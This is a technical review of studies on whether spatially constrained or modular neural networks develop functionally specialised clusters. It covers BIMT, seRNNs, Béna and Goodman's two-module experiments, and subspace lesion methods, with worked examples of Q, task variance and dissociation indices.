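The network that split into halves was trained on two unrelated formulas, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. One half of the trained network connects only to x₂ and x₄, and the other only to x₁ and x₃. This wiring is almost enough to show that the halves are functionally separate. Each has its own inputs and output, so damage to one could affect the other only through connections too weak to show up in the drawing. The penalty modestly raised the test loss, from 0.0058 to 0.0074.

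Liu and colleagues went on to write out the arithmetic that the surviving weights perform. The part of the network that squares a number x computes roughly

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x), where σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

This gives 0.98 at x = 1, close to the correct value, and a less accurate 0.83 at x = −1. An account this detailed is much stronger than a label on a cluster because anyone can check it against what the network does.

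Another network was trained to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². In one hidden layer, only three units remained active, and each represented one of the squares, which the outputs could then share. A third network computed the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). In one layer, only a single unit remained active, and its activity varied with the quantity under the square root. Every path from the inputs to the output passes through that layer, so any information about the inputs that reaches the output must pass through this unit. This shows that the network uses the unit, for which correlation alone would be weak evidence.

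Liu and colleagues took the network that sorted points into two crescents, set each surviving weight to zero in turn, and redrew the boundary between the classes. Every deletion caused errors, so all the remaining connections were necessary.

The evidence for separate functions is less clear in the arithmetic network, which adds two numbers modulo 59. The network looks like a tree with three roots. The units at two of the roots arrange the 59 numbers in a circle, and those at the third arrange them in a bow tie. Removing a module with a separate job should eliminate one ability and leave others intact, but this network performs only one task. When Liu and colleagues removed a module, accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module, while guessing would score 1.7%. They conclude that the modules cooperate in something like a majority vote, and note that other random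 starts mostly produced an odd number of modules.

The modules may each supply partial evidence that the network adds together. A majority vote does not fit these results well, because if each of three voters were usually right, the remaining two would still agree after one was removed. To see how partial evidence could combine, suppose a module places the numbers on a circle and scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the true sum. The true sum scores 1, but its two neighbours on the circle score 0.994, so a small error could give either of them the highest score. A module that orders the numbers differently gives the true sum different neighbours, and only the true sum scores highly in both. On this reading, all the modules are necessary, but none has a task that can be described without the others.

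A network that learned to combine reorderings of four objects shows most clearly how a readable structure can mislead. Each of the 24 reorderings can be represented by a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. The trained network kept exactly nine active input units, and Liu and colleagues take this as agreement with the mathematical theory. One unit did have a clear meaning, taking opposite values for even and odd reorderings. But the nine units used a different code from the matrices. When Liu and colleagues tested whether the units' activities were a linear transformation of the matrix entries, the best fit left a relative squared error of 0.56, and 100 random starts gave the same value.

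Liu and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to infer the slope of a line from one example and predict a new point. Several units were correlated with the slope, but no single unit determined it. Instead, pairs of units encoded it nonlinearly. So even in a heavily pruned network, each active unit does not always correspond to a single quantity.

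### Twenty tasks on a grid of 400 units

The formula networks each learned one small problem, so their wiring could be compared with a known solution. *Growing Brains* applies the same method to a recurrent network trained on 20 tasks, without a known solution for comparison. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary recurrent networks trained on these tasks already contain groups of units with similar activity. These groups have no relation to physical location. They may also be short-lived, because they can reflect correlations in the inputs and disappear when the inputs change. Liu and colleagues expect groups built into the wiring to last and to be reusable in new tasks, but they do not test this.

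The tasks imitate experiments with rodents and monkeys and share many of their subtasks. The network has 53 inputs: two rings of 16 for the stimuli, 20 that indicate the current task and one for fixation, the signal that tells an animal to hold its gaze. To find groups of units with similar functions, Liu and colleagues used task variance, a measure from a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues. For unit i in a given task, it is

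TVᵢ = average over j and t of (hᵢ(j, t) − h̄ᵢ(t))²,

where hᵢ(j, t) is the unit's activity at time t under stimulus condition j, and h̄ᵢ(t) is its average over all conditions at that time. Suppose a unit's activity at some moment is 0, 0, 1 and 1 for four different stimuli. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A unit with an activity of 1 for all four stimuli has a variance of zero. It is active, but its activity does not depend on the stimulus.

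Each unit has a variance for each task, and dividing these variances by the largest gives a profile of the unit's relative involvement in the tasks. A unit with variances of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.10 in three tasks has the profile 1, 0.1 and 0.5. Clustering then groups units with similar profiles. Task variance measures selectivity, so it cannot show whether the network's answer depends on the unit. Units in one group may also do different things within the same tasks, such as holding a position in memory and preparing the response to it.

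After training with BIMT, only about 100 of the 400 units had a total task variance above 0.001. Most of them lay near the middle of the grid, and units with similar profiles formed coloured patches on the map. To test whether the patches were real, Liu and colleagues measured the share of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and the average size of the groups in space. Low values on either measure mean that functionally similar units are close together.

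They then shuffled the important units 10,000 times and recomputed both measures each time. If function were unrelated to position, a trained network should have values similar to those of its shuffles. This was true of networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty, but the BIMT network had significantly lower values than its shuffles on both measures.

The other two networks predictably failed this test, because their training treats all positions alike. They may still have functional groups whose members are scattered over the grid, but neither measure could detect such groups.

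The BIMT result is more informative. The penalty and the swaps depend only on weights and lengths, not on task variance. They explain why strongly connected units lie close together, but neighbours would have similar task profiles only if connected units also tend to be involved in the same tasks. The argument depends on this link between wiring and function, and the shuffles support it in this network.

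Spatial order also seemed to have a practical benefit. For a given error, the BIMT network needed fewer active units and less total wire than the L1 network. But BIMT and L1 had about the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity in two further versions, one with the units in a line instead of on a grid, and one with a line of units trained on the harder set of 84 tasks. In both versions, functionally similar units still lay closer together than in the shuffles. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a network can gain spatial order without losing accuracy or sparsity, which is a weaker claim than saying that spatial order improves them.

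### Spatial order and mixed responses

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2023, using a different penalty and many more networks. They trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 networks with a plain L1 penalty, each with 100 recurrent units, on a single inference task in which the network chooses the option that leads towards a remembered goal. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's announcement, *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), the seRNNs developed characteristics and tactics similar to those found in human brains.

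The seRNNs had a higher average Q than the L1 networks. The preprint gives the difference as a Cohen's d of 1.07, so the two averages were 1.07 standard deviations apart. This difference is large, but the groups overlap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen seRNN would be more modular than a randomly chosen L1 network about 78% of the time.

Units with similar functions also lay near each other in the seRNNs. This study trained 1,000 networks of each kind, so it shows much better than *Growing Brains* how results vary between training runs. But each network learned only a single task, which makes dividing the work less useful. A cluster could specialise only in part of that task, such as storing the goal or comparing the options.

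Achterberg and colleagues found that the units had mixed selectivity, meaning that single units responded to combinations of task variables. This complicates the idea of separate parts. If units in one region respond mainly to the goal but also to the options, and units in another region do the reverse, a map of the network will show clear spatial order. Yet silencing the first region might disrupt both remembering the goal and comparing the options. The spatial grouping supports the claim that function is related to position, but the same units may serve more than one function.

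Sheeran and colleagues reproduced the higher Q of seRNNs in 2024, but they analysed weights and dynamics, so their work supports only the structural half of the claim. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) also concerns structure, and relates the emergence of efficient wiring in cognitive recurrent networks to their size.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) tests whether spatial constraints help a network learn. Its networks have to recognise a sample stimulus among later test stimuli despite distractors. In one version, all units receive the inputs and contribute to the decision. In another, inputs enter only at units assigned to the visual cortex, and the decision comes only from units assigned to the association cortex. A third version adds the penalty based on cortical distances, and the paper reports that it learns better.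 This result is a practical argument for spatial constraints, but it is weaker evidence about where functions arise on their own, because the designers chose where signals enter and leave. Di Ferdinando and colleagues had made the same criticism of Jacobs and Jordan's work.

### Whether the task needs the cluster

The results from recurrent networks show that nearby units respond in similar ways, but this similarity can have a trivial cause. If a unit receives most of its input from a neighbour through one strong connection, the two will have nearly the same task variance, whether or not the rest of the network uses both.

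The penalty partly addresses this worry because it removes connections that the task does not need, so units that keep their connections through a long training run probably contribute something. But a useful unit need not belong to a part with its own function. The three modules in the modular addition network looked like separate parts, yet removing any one of them damaged the same task. *Growing Brains* does not report lesioning its patches. Silencing a patch whose units vary mostly in memory tasks might harm only those tasks, harm nearly all 20, or change very little. The paper's map of task variance is compatible with all three outcomes.

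## The view that structural clusters need not have functions

In a spatially trained network, clusters and any functions they have form together, so it is hard to tell what the clustering itself contributes. Béna and Goodman separated the two by building networks that had two clusters from the start. They trained these networks on a task that divides naturally in two and measured whether each cluster took on one half. If strong clustering were enough to give clusters functions, each cluster should specialize here, because the boundary between the clusters already matches the division of the task.

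### Two modules and one bit

Each network in the main experiment has two modules of 25 recurrent units. Connections are dense within each module, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exist. There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction, so the network has all of them when p = 1 and one in each direction when p = 0.0016.

Each module sees an image of one handwritten digit. The right answer is always one of the two digits, and their parity decides which. For example, the answer might be the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise, so that 4 and 7 give 7. (Pairs of equal digits make this question slightly lopsided, so the networks also learn its mirror image, which asks for the other digit.)

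A module that has recognised its own digit still needs the parity of the other digit (whether it is even or odd). Parity is one bit, whereas the full identity of a digit takes about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). In an ideal modular solution, each module recognises its own digit, sends that digit's parity to the other module, and receives no information about the other digit except its parity.

The network runs for two to five time steps, with both images present throughout. Each module has its own output, and the module with the largest output value gives the network's answer. The modules can therefore affect each other only through the connections between them. During training, the loss corrects the answering module directly and reaches the other module only through those connections.

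This design makes Q easy to calculate. With n units per module, there are 2n² connections inside the modules and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Each module has half of all the connection ends, so the share expected by chance is 1/2. Therefore

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

| p | Connections each way | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
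| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.33 | about 208 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.11 | about 69 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

The maximum value of Q is 0.5, which the network would reach only with no connections between the modules. Near this maximum, large changes in the wiring have little effect on Q. Going from 69 connections each way to a single one raises it by less than 0.1.

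### Scoring specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, which correspond to three of the four criteria they adapted from Fodor.

Probing tests whether a module has a sub-function. If a module is specialised, a probe can decode the module's own digit from its activity, but not the other digit.

The lesion measure tests whether the modules are separately modifiable. A new readout learns to identify both digits from the two modules together, while the trained network stays frozen. If the modules are separately modifiable, silencing one should stop the readout from identifying one digit but not the other.

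Domain specificity is measured by how strongly a module's activity correlates across pairs of examples that share one of the digits. If the first module processes only the first digit, its activity should be more similar in pairs that share that digit than in an average pair, and sharing the second digit should make no difference.

Each measure gives a number M(m, k) for the link between module m and digit k. Rescaling makes the three comparable:

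R(m, k) = (M(m, k) − M₀) / (1 − M₀),

where M₀ is the value when there is no link. For probing, this is the 10% that guessing would score. A module's specialisation is the difference between its two values, F(m) = R(m, 1) − R(m, 2), and the score for the whole network is

F = |F(A) − F(B)| / 2,

where A and B are the two modules.

As an invented example, if probes of module A identify the first digit 91% of the time and the second 55% of the time, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and F(A) is 0.4. If module B has the same values with the digits swapped, F(B) is −0.4 and the network scores 0.4. If the probe for each module's weaker digit did no better than chance, the score would be 0.9. If both modules specialise in the same digit to the same degree, their values cancel and the network scores zero, which is correct because the modules do not specialise in different digits.

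A module therefore scores lower if it contains information about the other digit, whether or not it uses that information. This applies even to the lesion measure, because it tests a new readout rather than the network's own output. The three measures gave similar results, and Béna and Goodman take this as a sign that functional modularity is a meaningful concept despite disputes over its definition. But since all three measure where information about the digits is, their agreement is weaker support for a claim about what each module does.

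### Strong clustering, weak specialisation

The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, a level that Béna and Goodman describe as very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In the first version of the work, which Béna and Goodman posted in June 2021, the modules had 100 units and also needed extreme sparsity to specialise.

The rise looks sharp partly because of the scale. Q changes little near its maximum, so a large reduction in communication covers only a small part of the axis. The relationship is easier to see when plotted against the logarithm of p, but this doesn't solve the practical problem for someone reading a wiring diagram. Networks with a Q of 0.40 and 0.49 both look strongly modular, even though the first has about eleven times as many connections between its modules as the second.

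So few connections are enough to mix the functions partly because each connection carries a number rather than just a bit. A unit whose activity took ten distinct levels, one for each digit, could send a digit's identity over one connection in one time step. Trained units rarely encode digits this neatly, but at p = 0.11 each unit receives nearly three connections from the other module on average, and the signals may have several time steps to cross. The dense wiring inside the receiving module then spreads the signals among its units.

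The loss also does not reward modules for withholding information. To send only parity, a module would have to send the same signals for 3, 5 and every other odd digit. But a unit that helps to recognise digits will usually respond differently to a 3 and a 5, and its outgoing connections pass this difference on. Training removes the difference only if passing it on makes the answers worse. Passing it on may even improve them, since a module with information about both digits can answer without relying on the other module.

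Near-maximal specialisation came with poor performance. Accuracy rose with p, and the networks with the sparsest communication scored only about 60%. Two modules that recognised their digits perfectly but picked one to report at random would score about 55%, because one pair in ten has equal digits and either answer is then right. The modules in the sparsest networks therefore stayed specialised largely because they had hardly learned to combine their information. Cutting connections would not be enough to produce specialised modules that also solve the joint task well.

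The theoretical study *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* examines how linear modules, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, learn the components of a task. It makes the compatible point that a modular architecture can guarantee that parts combine without guaranteeing that any part specialises.

### Conditions that favour specialisation

Béna and Goodman went on to vary the data, the resources and the architecture, to find out when specialisation does appear.

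In the main experiment, the two digits were independent. Real-world features often go together, as when pictures of horses have green backgrounds more often than pictures of cars do. To imitate this, Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to be equal. A strong association prevented specialisation, because each module's own digit then provided a good deal of information about the other. If the digits always matched, there would be no separate functions to find. Drawing the two inputs from different sets of letters strengthened specialisation. Béna and Goodman's explanation is that skill at recognising one set transfers less well to the other, and a module needs more capacity to handle both.

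Scarce resources also favoured specialisation, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the main factor was the number of connections between modules, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, cutting these connections could not block that information. Specialisation was then weaker overall and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

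This second case is closer to many spatially trained networks, where the designer does not assign inputs to clusters. There, sparse wiring between two clusters would not stop both from performing the same computation on the same inputs, but a shortage of units or a penalty that removes input connections might. In the formula network of Liu and colleagues that split into halves, training itself produced separate input pathways, the arrangement in which Béna and Goodman found the most specialisation.

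Specialisation was also stronger when the modules fed a common readout than when they competed to answer, and a narrow layer of five units before the readout increased it further. Béna and Goodman suggest that the narrow layer limits how much of the computation the readout can do, which leaves more to the modules. With a common readout, specialisation no longer required extreme limits on resources. The weak specialisation at a Q above 0.4 therefore comes from an architecture whose output stage discourages specialisation, although its separate inputs encourage it.

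### Specialisation within a trial

A single score per network cannot show whether specialisation changes over time. Béna and Goodman also computed a score for each module at every time step, in networks with separate inputs and a common readout. A score of 1 means that the module carries information only about the first digit, −1 means only about the second, and 0 means that it is not specialised for either digit.

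When the images stayed the same throughout a trial, each module was specialised until communication began. If there were many connections, specialisation then dropped at once and fell no further. When Béna and Goodman changed when the modules could start communicating, the drop moved to the new start time. They suggest that one exchange is enough with a constant image, because the modules have nothing new to send at later steps.

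To test this explanation, they mixed other images into each digit as noise that changed at every step, so each step provided some new evidence about the digit. In highly interconnected networks, specialisation now kept falling after the first drop, especially when the noise was strong.

In another version, each input began as pure noise and its digit appeared at a random time. Neither module was specialised before a digit appeared. When the first digit appeared, both modules began to specialise in it, because the second digit's module had nothing else to represent. Once the second digit appeared, each module specialised in its own digit, and then specialisation declined as information crossed between them. All these shifts were faster in networks with more connections.

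Béna and Goodman conclude that a static notion of specialisation is probably too simple. A cluster recorded late in a trial may be mixed even if it was specialised a few steps earlier. This matters for recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks, where a trial often has separate periods for a stimulus, a delay and a choice. Averaging over all three periods could hide a division of labour that holds in only one of them.

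However, the shifts do not prove that the modules changed function. While only the first digit is visible, the second module's preference for it shows which information is available. The module may hold a copy of what it has received without helping to recognise the digit. Testing whether it helps would require silencing the module at different moments in the trial and checking when the network's own answers become less accurate.

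### From built-in modules to spatial clusters

In these experiments the designer fixes the boundary before training. Few connections cross it, but the network can use them without penalty. Under a wiring cost, a connection between clusters survives only if it is useful enough to the task, so the boundary can move to where few important exchanges cross it. Béna and Goodman show that a built-in boundary does not produce separate functions by itself, even when it is in the right place for the task, but they do not show that a boundary formed during training is unrelated to function. Penalizing the weights between their two modules, with the number of connections held fixed, would make their experiments more comparable to training under a wiring cost.

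Some of the evidence from the previous section fits both views. The network that computed two unrelated formulas has no visible connections between its halves, so its Q is near the maximum for two groups, where Béna and Goodman also find specialisation. The two views differ on networks that have clear clusters but also a fair number of links between them, like the 400-unit network trained on 20 tasks. Clune and colleagues' evolved retina networks, with a median Q of 0.42, are in this middle range, yet a minority of runs still produced a perfect detector for each side. A network with a moderate Q can therefore have separate functions when selection shapes its wiring to the task.

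*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability during training concentrates the weights within modules but lowers accuracy, and that the modules do not develop meaningful roles in the task. The paper proposes competition between modules instead. Its test covers only one kind of function, in which a module's activity follows particular classes of input. Still, the result extends the doubt about whether modules have functions from those with built-in boundaries to those whose boundaries are strengthened by a training objective.

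Comparing Q across these studies needs some care because Béna and Goodman compute it from the number of connections, not their weights. Training can therefore strengthen a few links between the modules without changing the score. At p = 0.11, if the connections between modules became three times as strong on average as those within them, a Q computed from weights would be about 0.25 instead of 0.40. A spatial network with a weighted Q of 0.4 may thus have less communication between its clusters than Béna and Goodman's network with the same score. They acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, and did not systematically test alternatives.

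The functional measures also miss one division of labour. When the modules compete to answer, one often becomes the main decision-making module while the other supplies it with information. The deciding module needs information about both digits, so its specialisation is close to zero. Suppose probes give it rescaled values of 0.9 for both digits, while the informing module has 0 for the first digit and 0.9 for the second. The module scores are 0 and −0.9, and the network scores only 0.45, half of what two equally capable modules with separate digits would get, even though the two modules have clearly different roles. Béna and Goodman concede that this is arguably a form of specialisation that their measures do not detect. It was more pronounced in networks with more connections, so some of the apparent loss of specialisation in those networks may be a change from one division of labour to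 another.

The small size of the networks also limits these findings. Each network had two modules of a few dozen units and learned one task with two parts. Béna and Goodman argue that if a static notion of specialisation already fails in so simple a case, it is unlikely to suffice for more complex systems. But they also say that the simplicity of the set-up may have prevented specialisation from emerging. Other work they cite suggests that networks with many tasks or changing environments might have more use for separate modules. The results are therefore good evidence against a general rule that structural modules specialise, but they do not show how often modules in larger networks do.

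Béna and Goodman comment only briefly on spatially embedded networks. They accept that seRNNs and BIMT networks become modular and small-world, but point out that both methods needed an additional regulariser or optimisation technique, presumably the communicability factor in seRNNs and the swapping of units in BIMT. This is a good reason not to treat these networks as proof that wiring economy alone creates modules, but it somewhat overstates the case, since BIMT's distance term had some effect without swaps and Clune and colleagues needed only a connection cost. Béna and Goodman regard it as an open question whether structural and functional modularity can both emerge from such low-level principles outside a controlled set-up.

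A network could also score low if its functions were separate but did not follow the boundary between its modules. Béna and Goodman recognise that they could miss specialised structures spread across both modules, because they examine only the two they built. These structures might be scattered groups of units or, as Saha and colleagues propose, subspaces that involve the same units in different combinations. A probe could then read both digits from either module, even if the two functions were separate within the network.

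## The view that functions occupy directions of activity, not groups of units

In a network of 100 units, the activity at any moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. A function's subspace need not line up with any of these axes, so silencing a group of units may damage several functions even if those functions are separable. Saha and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that single units are not specialised from the claim that the network's computation is not modular. Researchers often merge the two, but a network's computation can be modular even when its single units are not specialised.

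### Two functions in two units

Suppose a network with two units tracks two quantities, a for one task and b for another. Unit 1 has activity a + b, and unit 2 has activity a − b. The output weights recover a as half the sum of the two activities and b as half their difference.

Suppose the activity of unit 1 is a + b and the activity of unit 2 is a − b, so half their sum gives a and half their difference gives b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activities are 4 and 2. Silencing unit 1 changes them to 0 and 2, so the network's output for a is 1 and its output for b is −1. Silencing unit 2 changes them to 4 and 0, so both outputs are 2. Each lesion harms both functions, and a researcher who tested only single units would conclude that the network is not modular.

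The researcher could instead remove a direction. Subtracting the average activity, 3, from both units removes the sum and leaves 1 and −1. The network then reads a as 0 but still reads b correctly as 1. Setting both units to the average removes the difference, so the network reads b as 0 but still reads a correctly as 3. These two lesions form a double dissociation, even though both units respond to both quantities.

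Mixed responses do not guarantee that such directions exist. If both units had activity a + b, no direction would carry a without b.

### Why some networks specialise by unit

In the 2019 study that introduced task variance, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 cognitive tasks and found clusters of units with similar task profiles. Silencing one cluster mainly impaired "anti" tasks, which require a response in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Silencing each of two others mainly impaired decisions about stimuli in a different input channel.

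Yang and colleagues varied the training settings across 256 networks and found that the number of clusters depended most on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. More than 80% of networks with softplus (ln(1 + eˣ)) or rectified linear units, whose activity is never negative and has no upper limit, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a rectified tanh, which ranges from 0 to 1, had only two clusters, the fewest the method allowed. They did not establish why the activation function had this effect.

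In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) propose that a network has to keep computations that might interfere with each other in perpendicular subspaces to perform well. If unit activity can only be positive and the loss penalises activity, these subspaces tend to line up with units.

Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. If activity can't be negative, neither can the products, so the sum is zero only if no unit is active in both patterns. A network could avoid this restriction by letting units vary around a high baseline, but that would increase the penalty.

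*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory with a cost on activity, in which the best representation splits into modules if the data include every combination of the variables' extreme values. In the two-unit example, let a and b range from 0 to 1. If b can be 1 while a is 0, unit 2 needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative activity. If b never exceeds a, unit 2 needs no baseline, and the mixed code, with both activities divided by √2, has the same total squared activity as a code with one unit for each quantity.

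Rectified tanh makes the explanation less certain. Driscoll and colleagues report that their networks with non-negative units had sparse task profiles, with each unit involved in few parts of the tasks. Rectified tanh is also non-negative, yet most of Yang and colleagues' networks that used it had only two clusters. The studies used different measures and training settings, so they do not show whether the lower limit on activity or the absence of an upper limit is what matters.

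### Computations shared between tasks

Driscoll and colleagues also examined what the clusters compute. They trained networks on 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity stays wherever on the ring the stimulus put it. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for such a structure and the activity around it when they recur across similar computations.

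To test whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually changed the input from one task's to the other's and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the relevant points moved smoothly, without appearing, disappearing or changing stability. Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring, whether the network had to respond in that direction or the opposite one.

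In a softplus network of 128 units, silencing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points hardly changed while the stimulus was on, but during the response the ring of fixed points no longer rotated into the directions that affect the output, so the stored information did not reach it. This links a group of units to a particular step of the computation, which task variance alone could not do. The network had all-to-all connectivity and no penalty designed to make it modular, so functional groups can arise without spatial embedding.

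Tanh networks grouped the task periods in a similar way. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that these networks also have clusters, but that the clusters are not aligned with units. This evidence comes from correlations between patterns of variance, so it doesn't show that one can damage such a cluster selectively.

### Searching for the right directions

Saha and colleagues test this with lesions. They look for a matrix Q that turns a network's activity h into new coordinates,

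z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res),

where z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and z_res holds everything else. They define three levels of modularity by restricting Q.

At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units, so each function must have its own units. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the space, which would separate the sum and difference in the two-unit example. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number is within a limit. The condition number is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any direction. The levels are nested because every reordering is an orthogonal matrix and every orthogonal matrix is invertible.

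The linear level is useful when the functions' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose function A affects only unit 1, while function B affects both units equally, so that the units' activities are h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b. The directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put each on its own axis. But the linear coordinates z_A = h₁ − h₂ and z_B = h₂ equal a and b.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues freeze the trained network and train Q together with two linear readouts, one to produce the correct answers for task A from z_A alone and the other to produce those for task B from z_B alone. This objective rewards each subspace for containing enough information for its own task, but does not penalise it for containing information about the other task.

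They lesion a subspace by applying Q at every time step, setting z_A or z_B to zero, and transforming back with Q⁻¹ before the network continues. They then measure the network's own accuracy on 500 held-out trials per task. Unlike a probe, this test shows whether the network depends on those directions.

The double dissociation index summarises the two lesions:

DDI = min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), or 0 if the difference is negative.

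S_A is the accuracy lost on task A when its own subspace is removed, and C_A is the accuracy lost on task A when B's subspace is removed. S_B and C_B are defined the same way for task B. A high score requires each lesion to damage its own task much more than the other task. A score of zero means that the collateral damage was at least as large as the weaker of the two intended effects, which can happen even when both lesions reduce accuracy.

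### What the lesions found

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units trained to more than 95% accuracy on each of 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared Anti, one of the "anti" tasks, with DM1, in which the network reports the stronger of two stimuli. These tasks share no computation, so a modular network should be able to keep them separate.

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
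|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores are based on assigning each unit to one of two tasks by comparing its variance in each. In the softplus network, 74% of units varied mainly in one task, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Silencing the more specialised tanh units impaired the other task so much that the score was zero. A trained search for a better assignment of units raised the score only to 0.08. Rotation raised it much more, so the functions were partly separable even though Saha and colleagues found no grouping of units that separated them.

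A score of 1 would be hard to reach on these tasks. Responses within 36 degrees of the correct direction count as correct, so random responses would be correct 20% of the time. If a lesioned network guessed at random, the highest possible score would be about 0.8. Relative to that maximum, the separation is nearly complete in the softplus network and moderate in the tanh network.

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task devised by Mante and colleagues. The network receives evidence about motion and colour together, and a context signal indicates which to report. Reordering and rotation gave scores near zero with subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, but linear maps separated the two functions using about 15 dimensions for each.

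| Lesion | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining dimensions | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller of the two intended losses is 31.4 points and the larger of the two collateral losses is 3.6, which gives a score of 0.28. Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the maximum score here is about 0.37. The last row limits what this result shows, because the remaining dimensions matter about equally to both functions. The two subspaces can be damaged selectively, but the computation they belong to also relies on shared activity.

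This experiment also shows that a correlation can be misleading about what a network uses. For motion and for colour, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the evidence. The two directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance and were almost perpendicular, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network evidently did not depend on it.

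### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough search might find a separation that the network does not use. Testing on held-out trials partly addresses this objection, because a map fitted to chance features of the training trials should not produce selective effects on new ones. The limit on the condition number also helps, because without it a lesion could disrupt the network by driving its activity far outside its normal range. Removing a coordinate after a rotation never enlarges the activity, but removing one after a strongly uneven linear map can enlarge it by up to a factor equal to the condition number.

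Saha and colleagues ran further controls on the ten motion-and-colour networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts but in other directions. These scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The maps' flexibility alone therefore does not produce the result. Neither control is very demanding, however, because a random subspace is unlikely to match a function and shuffled answers contain no real function to find.

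Pairs of real tasks that overlap are a harder test. DM1 requires the same comparison of stimuli as a version that adds a delay and a version where the network has to ignore a second input channel. The highest linear scores for these pairs were about 0.05 in softplus networks and below 0.01 in tanh networks. Although there were real answers to learn in both cases, the search could not separate the tasks. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that tasks share motifs, since two tasks that depend on the same motif should not dissociate.

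Some of the reported advantage of flexible maps may come from selection. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are the best over several subspace sizes and condition-number limits. During training, Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that did best on a proxy for selective damage. They included the starting map among the candidates and built the more flexible maps from the less flexible ones, so flexible maps had an advantage by design. Selection could inflate small differences between levels, but it is unlikely to explain the contrast between separate and overlapping tasks, because the overlapping pairs had the same advantages.

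The method also requires the researcher to name two functions before searching for them, whereas a cluster in a wiring diagram suggests where to look before any function is known. The method cannot yet divide a network into all its parts, and Saha and colleagues leave decomposition into more than two functions as an open question.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

For pretrained models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that shared one property but not another, such as the same scene in two artistic styles. They then checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the property that subspace was meant to capture.

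In Swin-Base, a vision model, an image's neighbours were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style in the style subspace as in the content subspace when the transformation Q could only reorder units. The ratio rose to 7.2 when Q was a rotation and 16.1 when it was a linear map. Language models showed a similar pattern for syntax and meaning.

The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measure retrieval, so they show that style and content information can be separated without showing that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues note that they have not removed the content subspace to test whether the model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture. Their only causal evidence comes from their recurrent networks.

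### What a wiring cost might change

On the subspace view, spatial training could take functions that occupy subspaces that mix units and give them their own units, because a penalty on individual weights treats the unit axes differently from other directions. The other views leave out this possible role.

Suppose the two-unit network has to store both quantities. At each step, a shrinks to 0.9 of its value and b to 0.5. If each quantity has its own unit, the units need connections to themselves of 0.9 and 0.5 and none to each other. If a is stored in the sum of the units' activities and b in the difference, each unit needs a connection of 0.7 to itself and 0.2 to the other. Ignoring nonlinearity, both networks store the quantities equally well.

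| Penalty | One unit per quantity | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wiring cost, units 5 apart | 0 | 2 |

A penalty on squared weights does not favour either arrangement, but an L1 penalty favours specialised units, and a wiring cost favours them more strongly the farther apart the units are. By this reasoning, spatial training should push distant clusters towards separate functions.

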